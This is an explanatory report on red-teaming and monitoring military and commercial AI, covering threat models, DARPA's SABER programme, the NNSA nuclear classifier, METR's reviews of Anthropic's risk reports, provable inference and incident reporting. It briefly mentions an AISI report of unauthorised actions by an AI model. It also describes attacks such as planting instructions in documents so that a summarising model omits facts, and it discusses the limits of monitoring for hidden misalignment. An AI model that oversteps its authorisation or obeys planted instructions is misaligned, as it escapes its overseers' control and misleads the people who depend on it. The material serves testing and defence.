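A red team starts by writing a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. For the launcher-hunting drone, the attacker might be an army that has 30 launchers to hide and plenty of netting, but has never seen the detector. For a language model that summarises captured reports, it might be an intelligence service that can plant text in the reports but can't reach the network. The National Academies also want the US Air Force to study an enemy who tries to break into its computers before attacking a model. Careless users, such as an analyst who asks why a brigade moved when it hadn't, need their own threat model because they aren't attacking the system.

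The team and the system's owner then agree on how much access the team will have. Without a copy of the model, the team has to try inputs and watch the answers, as an enemy with a stolen terminal might. With full access, the team finds more failures per day, but some of them may be ones that no real enemy could discover.

A red team's attack budget covers people, days, computing power and the number of attempts. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, a team that makes 500 has a 39% chance of seeing it work, and a team that makes 5,000 has a 99% chance. A report that a red team "found nothing" means little unless it also gives the budget. *AI Red Teaming*, from CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, notes the common view that AI systems often need several trials before they misbehave, and adds that ordinary software can be just as unpredictable.

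The red team and the developers should agree on scoring rules before the attacks begin, or they will argue over the results. A detector has failed if it misses a launcher for the whole flight, but probably not if it loses the launcher in one video frame and finds it in the next. The team should also record what each attack required, because a failure that an adversary can cause with a roll of netting is more urgent than one that requires a spy inside the contractor's office.

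After the developers make a fix, the red team repeats the attacks that worked and then varies them, since retraining may have taught the detector to recognise only one net. Someone also has to rerun the ordinary tests, as after any retraining. The National Academies recommend that official testers add the red team's attacks to their own tests where they can detect those attacks. Nobody can search exhaustively for backdoor triggers, so the Academies suggest that testers make the model fail through a simulated backdoor and check whether a separate monitoring system detects the failure.

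### Why the results are not failure rates

One successful attack proves that a failure exists. It doesn't show how often the failure will occur, because the team chose its inputs in order to cause failures. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails on input *x* and 0 if it doesn't. If *p*(*x*) is how often *x* occurs in use and *q*(*x*) is how often the red team tries it, then

failure rate in use = Σ *p*(*x*)*F*(*x*), and

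red team's success rate = Σ *q*(*x*)*F*(*x*).

A good red team tries to make its attacks succeed as often as possible, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often the system will fail in use. Suppose a red team plants instructions in 500 reports and gets a language model to omit a port from 40 of the summaries, a success rate of 8%. If only one captured report in 100,000 contains such an instruction today, the attack causes almost no omissions. If the enemy learns that the attack works, the instruction could appear in every report.

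Two teams working separately can give a rough idea of how many faults remain. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, then the second team found a quarter of the faults the first team found. If it also found a quarter of all faults, there are 60 in total. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain.

This calculation assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. But teams that have read the same research will try the same tricks. If 12 faults were on both lists, the estimate would be 25 faults in total, with only two left to find, even though both teams might have overlooked the same dozens of faults. The number of faults also doesn't measure how much harm they will do.

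### The Pentagon's medical chatbots

The Pentagon's AI office has published results from a trial of crowdsourced red-teaming, in which many people without specialist training in attacks look for faults. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 military clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, and found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the trial with the Defense Health Agency, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

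Clinicians were a sensible choice of testers, since a skilled hacker might not notice that a summary had left out a drug allergy. The 200 participants produced 800 findings, or about four each, but whether that is a lot depends on how many conversations each person had. MeriTalk omitted the word "potential" and reported more than 800 vulnerabilities, though further checking might have shown that some were harmless or duplicates.

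The trial ended by 2 January 2025, when the Pentagon announced its results. Its most lasting product may be the test data the Pentagon hoped to make from it, because testers can rerun those cases on each new model. The method would be hard to use on a secret network. Two hundred testers would each need a clearance and a need to know, and admitting that many people to a compartment would weaken the protection it gets from limiting access.

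### SABER and battlefield systems

In 2025, DARPA began looking for teams for its SABER programme, which aims to build a model red team that can attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft under field conditions. The targets are systems that could be in service within one to three years, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), GovernmentContracts.us' copy of an official notice.

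DARPA says it started SABER because researchers had tested data poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft mostly in controlled conditions, and nobody had demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. As a result, DARPA writes, the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA that there was no well-developed way to assess systems already in the field. The armed forces had therefore fielded AI without a mature way to find out how easily it could be fooled. This doesn't show that the systems are easy to fool, and the printed patches that failed in the Californian desert suggest that some attacks may be harder outdoors than in the laboratory.

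The programme's design should make its results more realistic than earlier ones. Its test systems include an off-road vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider effects on several sensors. A painted pattern that hides a truck from a colour camera, for example, would not hide the heat of its engine from a thermal camera. DARPA also planned to combine specialists in computer intrusion with specialists in physical attacks, and to vary how much the team knows about the target to see how much access matters. The results could help to settle how much protection an army gets from keeping a model secret.

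DARPA's programme pages describe aims and methods, not findings. Detailed findings may never be public, because an enemy could use them. The National Academies also want some of this research classified because the enemy's own AI may have the same weaknesses. They raise the idea of "battle reserve" models, which an army would keep out of use until a war starts so that the enemy can't study them beforehand.

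### The nuclear-question classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, has tested commercial models to find out whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear bomb. A company can't easily answer that question alone, as Anthropic acknowledged in a statement quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Staff without clearances can't tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, and experts with clearances may not be allowed to explain the errors to them.

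The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) red-teamed successive versions of Claude on Amazon servers approved for Top Secret work, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, a summary of a Wired article. The tests led Anthropic to build a classifier with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. The classifier is a model that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign.

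Putting a nuclear secret in a public chatbot's filter is risky because the filter's developers would see the secret and an attacker could probe the filter to find out which details trigger it. Cleared experts can reduce the risk by writing a list of warning signs general enough to share. The company can then make up conversations that match the list, along with harmless ones about power stations, cancer treatment or arms control, and use them to train and test the filter. But like simulated radar images, invented conversations contain only what their creators thought of, and a real bomb-maker may ask in some other way.

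In preliminary testing, the classifier was 96% accurate, but accuracy doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. In a test with 100 concerning conversations and 100 benign ones, 96% accuracy means eight errors. The table shows the cases where all eight are misses and where all eight are false alarms, and what each would mean for a million conversations of which 100 were concerning.

| | All eight errors are misses | All eight errors are false alarms |
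|---|---|---|
| Recall | 92% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 8% |
| Concerning conversations found | 92 | 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | About 80,000 |
| Precision | 100% | About 0.1% |

Even the first column is too optimistic about false alarms. If 100 benign conversations produce no false alarms, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 3%, which would still allow 30,000 false alarms in a million conversations. To show that there would be fewer than 100 in a million, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 realistic benign conversations and get no false alarms.

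Anthropic later used the classifier on live traffic. Plushcap's summary of the company's own account calls the deployment successful, but running a filter on real conversations doesn't show how often it errs. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations can't measure recall, and dangerous conversations are presumably so rare that a random sample of the rest would contain none. A reviewer without a clearance might also fail to recognise a dangerous conversation.

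Some critics doubt that the filter is needed. The Wired article points out that the basic science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help. This objection is fair for a government with its own physicists but weaker for a small group without them. The NNSA's test results could show whether any version of Claude gave useful help beyond what a library offers, but outsiders can't see them. Exchange Monitor's report predates the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in early 2026, so it doesn't show whether the tests have continued.

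### Government AI institutes

In late 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was still testing models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, draws on those tests to warn that several properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening. The institute's tests can also go wrong, as its August report of unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 showed.

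Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025.

A military user can learn something from an institute's test of a public model, such as how readily the model follows a planted instruction. But the version on a classified network may have different instructions, tools and safeguards, and it reads documents that the institute's testers may never have seen. Someone with access to that network has to repeat the important tests there.

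### What METR saw in Anthropic's private report

Anthropic's dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show how much a reviewer's opinion can depend on access. The secrets involved are commercial rather than military, and more of the process is public than it would be for a classified system.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their users' intentions. It claims, among other things, that the models probably can't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misbehaviour. The public version omits some evidence. METR's reviewers read the company's internal version.

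*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that the risk had indeed been low in July. The reviewers based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

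This last finding is the most relevant to classified systems. Even if every sentence in the public report was true, a careful reader of it would have had a higher opinion of the monitoring than a careful reader of the private report. A legislator who sees only the unclassified summary of a weapon's test is in the same position as the reader of the public report.

METR based this review only on the report and did not examine Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company's comments changed none of their conclusions. Readers have to take some of this on trust, because the power to veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it.

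Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in mid-October that METR researchers were now getting much the same access to internal systems as employees, and raised questions about how independent such evaluators can be. METR used this closer access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

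Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to say when the company had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and the report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR's earlier study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), similarly states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

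Defence testers could borrow this practice. An unclassified report might state that a detector failed one of its requirements, that the main evidence is secret, and that the public evidence alone would have made the detector look better. This would not show an enemy how to evade the detector, although the fact that it failed can sometimes be sensitive.

The public and private texts also differ in how they describe AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report stated in August that AI was speeding up the research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording is consistent with that figure, but "about two" would have told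 readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outside reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR thought the report's own evidence was too weak to support its conclusion, and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence.

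Preparing for a review can expose errors before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic found the first three of its internet incidents by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. In August, while preparing records for METR, its staff found a set of records that the search had missed. One of these contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

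Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. In Cotra's view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. An auditor can therefore only offer an opinion, so Cotra wants the evidence to be open to other researchers. This objection applies fully to a language model that might behave differently when it recognises a test, but it is much weaker for a launcher detector, because an auditor with enough labelled images can measure its recall.

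### Checking a system when both sides have secrets

An agency may be unable to show its test images to the supplier, and the supplier may not want the agency to copy its model. Several methods can produce a score that both sides accept.

| Method | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared evaluators | Outsiders with clearances examine the model and the data inside a secure room | Clearances, secure space and scarce experts | The agency can withdraw their access |
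| Sealed test set | The supplier hands over a model, and testers run it on images the supplier never sees | Collecting and labelling new images | The supplier gives up control of the model, and learns little about how to fix it |
| Secure hardware | A locked chip receives both secrets and releases only a score | Special equipment and a jointly checked program | Both sides have to trust the chip |
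| Cryptographic proof | Mathematics shows that a stated model produced a stated reply | Far more computing than running the model | The proof covers the calculation, not the quality of the test |

IARPA used sealed test sets in its search for backdoors, and the NNSA used cleared evaluators for its work in the Top Secret cloud. Both methods put the model where government testers could use it. A supplier may accept that for one customer but be less willing to give its best model to a dozen agencies and their contractors.

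Secure hardware could limit what each side reveals. The chip keeps its memory encrypted and issues a signed statement of which program it is running. After both sides inspect the scoring program and check the statement, the agency sends in its test images and the supplier its model, both encrypted. The program compares the model's answers with the ground truth, releases the recall and precision, and erases everything else. The test runs at close to normal speed. But researchers have extracted secrets from several chips of this kind, usually with physical access, so the agency would want the machine in its own building, and the supplier would object. The agency also has to limit the number of runs, because a supplier that could submit thousands of slightly different models could work out the correct answers from the scores.

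Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the chip. The supplier first publishes a commitment to its model, a piece of data that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, it then proves that it knows weights *W* such that

*W* matches the commitment, and *f*_W(*x*) = *y*.

The tester checks the proof without seeing *W*. If the supplier had secretly used a cheaper model, or someone had altered the reply in transit, no practical amount of computing could produce a valid proof. Once the tester has a proved reply to every test question, anyone who can see the questions and correct answers can calculate the score.

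Until recently, the largest language models were far too big for this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that its researchers built with outside cryptographers. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

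| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one high-end graphics chip |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |
| Computing per chip, compared with just running the model | About 72 times as much, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

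Producing and checking these proofs is practical for a test. A tester needs 2,995 cases to support a failure rate below 0.1%. If each is 1,024 tokens long, one chip could produce the proofs in about eight hours, they would fill 56 gigabytes, and an ordinary server could check them one after another in about 14 hours. Proving every reply that 100,000 Maven users receive would be much harder.

FlashProve does not by itself solve the agency's problem, because the computer that makes the proof needs both the weights and the prompt. If the prompts are secret, that computer has to be on the secret network, and the supplier has to allow its model there. The proof would then be most useful to people outside the agency. In principle, an agency could commit to a secret test set as well as a model, and prove to a legislature that the model scored, say, 85% on the test set without revealing either. The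 legislators would still need someone they trusted to confirm that the test images were realistic and the labels correct. A model with a backdoor would also pass, since the proof shows only which model gave the answers.

The prototype also has gaps. Its designers used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to verify the protocol's main security properties. But Pogorelec reports that they don't guarantee that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

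A supplier could still have one model tested and install another. To guard against this, an agency could ask for proof that a random sample of replies after installation came from the tested model. If the agency chose 300 of every 300,000 replies, after the model had answered, the proofs would add only about 7% to the computing needed to run the model. If 1% of the replies came from the wrong model, the agency would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

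## Monitoring in operation and reporting failures

Most of the Pentagon offices that GAO surveyed expected someone to keep monitoring their AI system after fielding. On a secret network, the people monitoring a system rarely have the ground truth they would need to count its errors, so they have to watch for signs that errors have become more likely. After a failure, investigators need records of what happened, and the people who noticed the failure need somewhere to report it.

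### Alarms that work without correct answers

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Input-shift alarm | A batch of recent inputs and a batch of test data | A measure of how much the two batches differ |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | One input | "Familiar" or "unfamiliar" |
| Model disagreement | One input, given to two or more models | Whether their answers match |
| Abstention | The model's answer and confidence score | The answer, or a referral to a person |

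An input-shift alarm might use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the brightness of this week's images with that of the test images. With 10,000 independent images in each batch, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions would exceed about 0.019 by chance 5% of the time. With a million in each, that threshold falls to about 0.0019, so a slightly cloudier week could set off the alarm. An operator who checks 50 measurements a day at the 5% level will average two or three false alarms a day when nothing has changed.

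The same alarm can miss a dangerous change that affects only a few images. If an enemy puts a new kind of netting on launchers in five of 10,000 images, the gap can grow by at most 0.0005. The alarm will also miss a change that affects only the labels, as when both sides in a war drive T-72s. The National Academies call detecting slow changes a major challenge. For example, an alarm that compares each week with the week before may never go off while dirt builds up on a lens.

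Operators can also watch the model's answers. If a detector labels 10% of objects as launchers in a region where only 2% are, it must be wrong about at least 8% of the objects. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this lower bound on error. But to use it, the operator has to know roughly what share of the objects are launchers.

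A detector of unfamiliar inputs examines one case at a time. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) describes the simplest version, in which the software marks an image as unfamiliar if the model's highest confidence score for it is below a cut-off. This fails when a model is confidently wrong, as the program in the Air Force's 2021 test was.

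If unfamiliar inputs are rare, most warnings about them will be false, and operators may start to ignore them. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest warning operators when a system nears the edge of the conditions it was designed for, but acknowledge that this edge may be hard to detect. As an alternative, they suggest adding a safety margin by designing the system for a wider range of conditions than anyone expects.

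Disagreement between models works well only if the models make different mistakes. When there are two possible answers, the models disagree on a share

*e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*

of cases, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates and *b* is the share of cases that both get wrong. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of cases. If they share most of their errors and *b* is 8%, they disagree on only 4%, and an operator might think them more reliable than they are. Zang and colleagues point out that models with the same design and training data are likely to share errors in this way.

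*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) instead uses an outside foundation model to help estimate the original model's accuracy. It blends the two models' answers according to their confidence and checks how often the original model agrees with the blend. Its estimates were consistently better than those of earlier methods. On a classified network, someone would first have to approve and install the second model, whose training data might include little about a secret type of launcher.

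A system that abstains refers its least certain cases to a person. Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 objects a day and refers the 100 with the lowest confidence scores. It misclassifies 40 of those and 45 of the other 900. If reviewers correct 30 of the 40, daily errors fall from 85 to 55. At five minutes per referral, reviewers spend a little over eight hours a day on the 100 cases.

A change in conditions can break this arrangement in two ways. If the scores fall, the detector may refer 400 cases a day, which would take 33 hours to review. If the scores stay high, referrals stay at 100 while errors accumulate among the other 900 cases. A strict cut-off can also make a system almost useless by rejecting most of its correct answers, as happened in Patel and Jung's lidar tests.

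Operators who review a system's output need monitoring too. Larwood and colleagues recommend looking for unusual patterns in how often operators accept the system's advice. If one alarm in ten is false, the chance that 50 in a row are genuine is about 0.5%, so an operator who accepts 50 in a row is probably not checking them properly.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives abstention a mathematical guarantee. The system returns a set of possible labels, such as "launcher or fuel truck", and a person can take over when the set contains more than one label.

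To set it up, developers take *n* labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each one, they subtract the model's confidence in the correct label from 1, so a high score means that the model did badly. They choose an acceptable error rate *α* and find the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. For a new image, the system includes every label whose score is no higher than that. The guarantee is

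P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − *α*.

With 99 examples and an *α* of 10%, *k* is 90. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. This probability holds even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, although a poor model will often return sets too large to be useful.

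The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the system puts every label with a confidence of at least 0.3 in the set, and in snow the correct label's confidence is below 0.3 in 40% of images. Only 60% of the sets will then contain the correct label, and nothing on the operator's screen will show that the guarantee has failed.

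Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. If 90% of images show desert and 10% show forest, the sets could contain the correct label for 99% of desert images and only 9% of forest images, and still reach 90% overall. If one image in 100 shows a launcher, the sets could omit "launcher" every time and still contain the correct label for 99% of images.

Developers can fix the launcher problem by calibrating on launchers alone. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 labelled launchers. But with so few examples, the true coverage depends heavily on which launchers are in the group, and about one such group in 20 would give a true coverage below roughly 85%.

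### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple way to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence scores. Testers measure the model's error rate on labelled data, then choose a threshold so that the share of those cases scoring below it equals the error rate. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of cases scoring above the threshold.

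Here is an example with ten labelled images and ten new ones:

| | Scores above the threshold of 0.70 | Scores below it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 (wrong), 0.74 | 0.66, 0.52 (wrong) |
| New images | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.68, 0.61, 0.57, 0.50 |

The model got two of the ten labelled images wrong, so the testers set the threshold at 0.70, with two of the labelled scores below it. Six of the ten new images score above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Averaging the new scores would give an estimate of 76%. The method doesn't identify which answers are wrong. The model was right about the labelled image that scored 0.66 and wrong about the one that scored 0.81.

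The next table shows how far several methods' estimates were from the true figure, in percentage points. Garg and colleagues tested on satellite images of buildings and land, and on everyday photographs that included kinds of object absent from the training data. Zang and colleagues tested on sea radar data.

| Test | Average confidence | Disagreement between two models | Confidence threshold | Optimal transport |
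|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 | Not tested |
| Photographs with new kinds of object (four datasets) | 22 to 30 | 21 to 30 | 7 to 18 | Not tested |
| Sea radar, two classes | 32.2 | Not tested | 27.1 | 2.2 to 3.8 |
| Sea radar, five classes | 38.3 | Not tested | 31.4 to 31.8 | 6.2 to 9.5 |

The radar figures give equal weight to each range of true error rates, so cases where the detector did very badly count for more than they would in an ordinary average. The threshold method underestimated errors most in these cases, which are also the ones where an operator most needs a warning.

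Zang and colleagues used 71 recordings that a radar on the Chinese coast made over three days, in seas of varying roughness. The targets included cargo ships, steel buoys and a simulated target added to the data. The researchers trained each of eight detectors on one recording and applied it to the other 70.

Their own method compares the detector's outputs with the proportions of targets and non-targets in the training data. Suppose 20% of the training examples were targets, but in a new batch of 100 the detector gives five a 95% probability of being a target and the other 95 a 5% probability. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 5%. The new method has to match 20 "target" labels to the 100 outputs, so 15 of them go to outputs with only a 5% probability of being a target. The average mismatch, which is the method's estimate of the error rate, is 18.5%.

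This works if 20% of the new cases are targets. That assumption probably held fairly well for a radar watching the same waters for three days. But if targets have become rarer and make up only 5% of the new cases, the detector may be working properly and the estimate of 18.5% is a false alarm. A commander searching for hidden launchers usually can't rely on the 20% assumption.

Every method of this kind needs an assumption like this. Garg and colleagues prove this by considering two possible worlds with the same new images but different correct labels. Image *x* shows a target with probability *P*(*x*) in one world and *Q*(*x*) in the other. An estimator has only the old labelled data, the new images and the model, which are identical in both worlds, so it must give the same estimate in both.

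Now take a model that answers "no target" wherever *P*(*x*) is larger than *Q*(*x*), and "target" wherever it is smaller. The model's error rates in the two worlds differ by

the average of |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)| over the new images,

which is greater than zero. One estimate can't equal two different error rates, so it must be wrong in at least one world. For example, a model might label 100 T-72s as enemy tanks. If all 100 belong to the enemy, its accuracy is 100%, and if half do, it is 50%. Any single estimate will be at least 25 points off in one of these cases.

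An assumption about how field data differ from training data can make it possible to estimate a detector's error rate from unlabelled images, but different assumptions can give different estimates. Suppose half the objects in the training data are launchers, and a crude detector labels every long object as a launcher. If 90% of launchers and 30% of other vehicles are long, its error rate is 20%. In the field, 36% of objects are long, and two explanations fit the unlabelled images. If long and short objects are each as likely to be launchers as before, the error rate has fallen to 17%. If the same shares of launchers and other vehicles are long as before, but launchers have become rarer, it has risen to 28%.

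Most methods for estimating accuracy without labels assume that the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Checking a small sample by hand avoids that assumption. If analysts correctly label 100 randomly chosen local images, they can measure an accuracy of about 80% to within eight percentage points. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful for deciding when and where analysts should label images.

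### Records for an investigator

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether other units are using the same faulty version |
| Input, including any database entries as they stood at the time | Whether the model received wrong information, and whether the failure happens again when testers rerun the case |
| Output and confidence score | Whether the model made the error, and whether a low score gave any warning |
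| What the operator's screen showed | Whether the warning reached the person making the decision |
| What the operator did, and when | How long the check took, and whether the operator overrode the model |
| Later correction | What was really there |

All six records have to survive, and someone has to match them to the same event. If each record has a 95% chance of surviving and being matched, independently of the others, investigators will have a complete set in only 74% of cases. The records also have to last until the investigation ends. The investigation into the 2023 strike in Syria took more than five months, so logs deleted after 90 days would have been gone before it finished.

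Storage is a fairly small problem for a detector. A 256-pixel square cut from an image takes about 131 kilobytes at two bytes per pixel, so a million of them a day would fill about 48 terabytes a year. A language model's log is harder to define because it must include the user's request, every document the model read, and any actions it took.

Isolated networks and compartments make it much harder to join the records. The original image might be on a Top Secret network, the detector's output on a Secret one, and the correction in a compartment that protects an informant. If the records have no shared identifier, investigators have to match them by time and place. At a million detections a day, a one-minute difference between two networks' clocks leaves about 700 possible matches.

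A partial solution is to give each case a random number at the start and attach it to every later record. Someone with access to all the compartments could then join the records without guessing. But the joined file might have to be classified higher than any of its parts, so fewer people could read it.

The May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a registry of version histories and performance for models on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms. The definition of those platforms excludes any that serve a single programme or mission, so the registry would probably not include a detector built into one type of drone. Another section would require the Pentagon's policies to cover the auditability of autonomous weapons and of software that influences decisions about using force.

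### Reporting in aviation and in the armed forces

Civil aviation combines compulsory and confidential reporting. American aircraft operators must notify federal investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also send confidential reports of smaller problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise someone for an unintentional violation that they report to NASA within ten days.

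Each kind of reporting finds incidents that the other would miss. An airline can't easily hide a crash, but a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway may be the only person who knows. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) says that aviation's databases of accidents and near misses have helped to develop safety procedures. In military AI, a near miss might occur when a detector mistakes a bus for a launcher but an analyst rejects the alarm.

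The Pentagon has tried to build something similar. In 2023, DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* that a new toolkit listed an AI Incident Repository, which was still in development and not yet available to staff. In June 2026, the law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents, so even if the repository had opened by then, it evidently didn't do this.

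Public databases can't fill this gap. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they contain only incidents that someone has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests treating their totals as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. For classified systems, the true number could be far higher.

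The House draft would set up a Pentagon programme much closer to aviation's. It would require prompt reports of AI vulnerabilities and incidents, including near misses, to a designated official, who would look for patterns across them. If an incident needed a response from the whole department, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. The programme would also have a way to get logs and model information promptly.

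Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report problems through a protected process. Under the draft, nobody would face punishment "on the basis of that report alone", but Wiley Rein warns that this may protect contractors less than they hope. An employer could still punish someone for a mistake that the report helped it find. The firm also notes that it's unclear who would have to report, and that contractors might become more reluctant to show the government unfinished models.

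The definition of an incident will affect what the programme finds. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes alleged harms where an AI system is "implicated", which would cover the Minab strike. The House draft covers events where an AI system "causes" unintended harm, as well as dangerous behaviour and serious losses of performance. If the Maven Smart System only repeated a wrong database entry, officials could argue that it worked as designed, so there was no AI incident to report. A broader definition would bring in more irrelevant reports but also catch failures that involve software, records and people together.

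*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) calls for a legally required system for incidents where AI threatens national security, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create new reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors. Since contractors often can't see what their models do on a classified network, their reports couldn't replace reports from users.

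### Secret databases and public summaries

The House draft would require the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031, with a classified annex if necessary. The report would give the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, the main trends and the corrective action taken.

The main objection is that an enemy could learn about weaknesses even from unclassified summaries. The Pentagon made a similar argument in 2026 when it withdrew 25 years of unclassified weapons-testing reports. According to the OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026), the Pentagon feared that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of vulnerabilities.

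This risk is real. A summary might report that a drone's detector failed in snow, while a contract notice names the unit that has the drone and a press photograph shows its sensor. An enemy could combine the three to work out when and where to move its launchers. But the objection is much weaker for broad counts. If a count showed that 30 of 50 incidents began with outdated records, Congress would know to ask about the databases without an enemy learning much of anything about how to hide a launcher.

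A useful summary could therefore group incidents by cause and state how many the Pentagon has fixed, without giving the place, sensor or conditions. It should also state how much the armed forces used the systems, which the House draft doesn't require. Fifty incidents in 10,000 uses would be far more worrying than 50 in 10 million. Even then, a rise in reports could mean that people had become more willing to report them, so Congress shouldn't treat the count as a failure rate.

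The classified database could be more dangerous than the public summary, because a single spy or intruder could steal a list of every known weakness. The Pentagon could limit the damage by leaving the details in their compartments and keeping only a central index, with the model version, the type of failure and a contact for each case. The index would have to be specific enough for staff to notice that ten compartments had reported the same fault. If it listed only "detector error", they would have to contact all ten to find out whether the faults matched.
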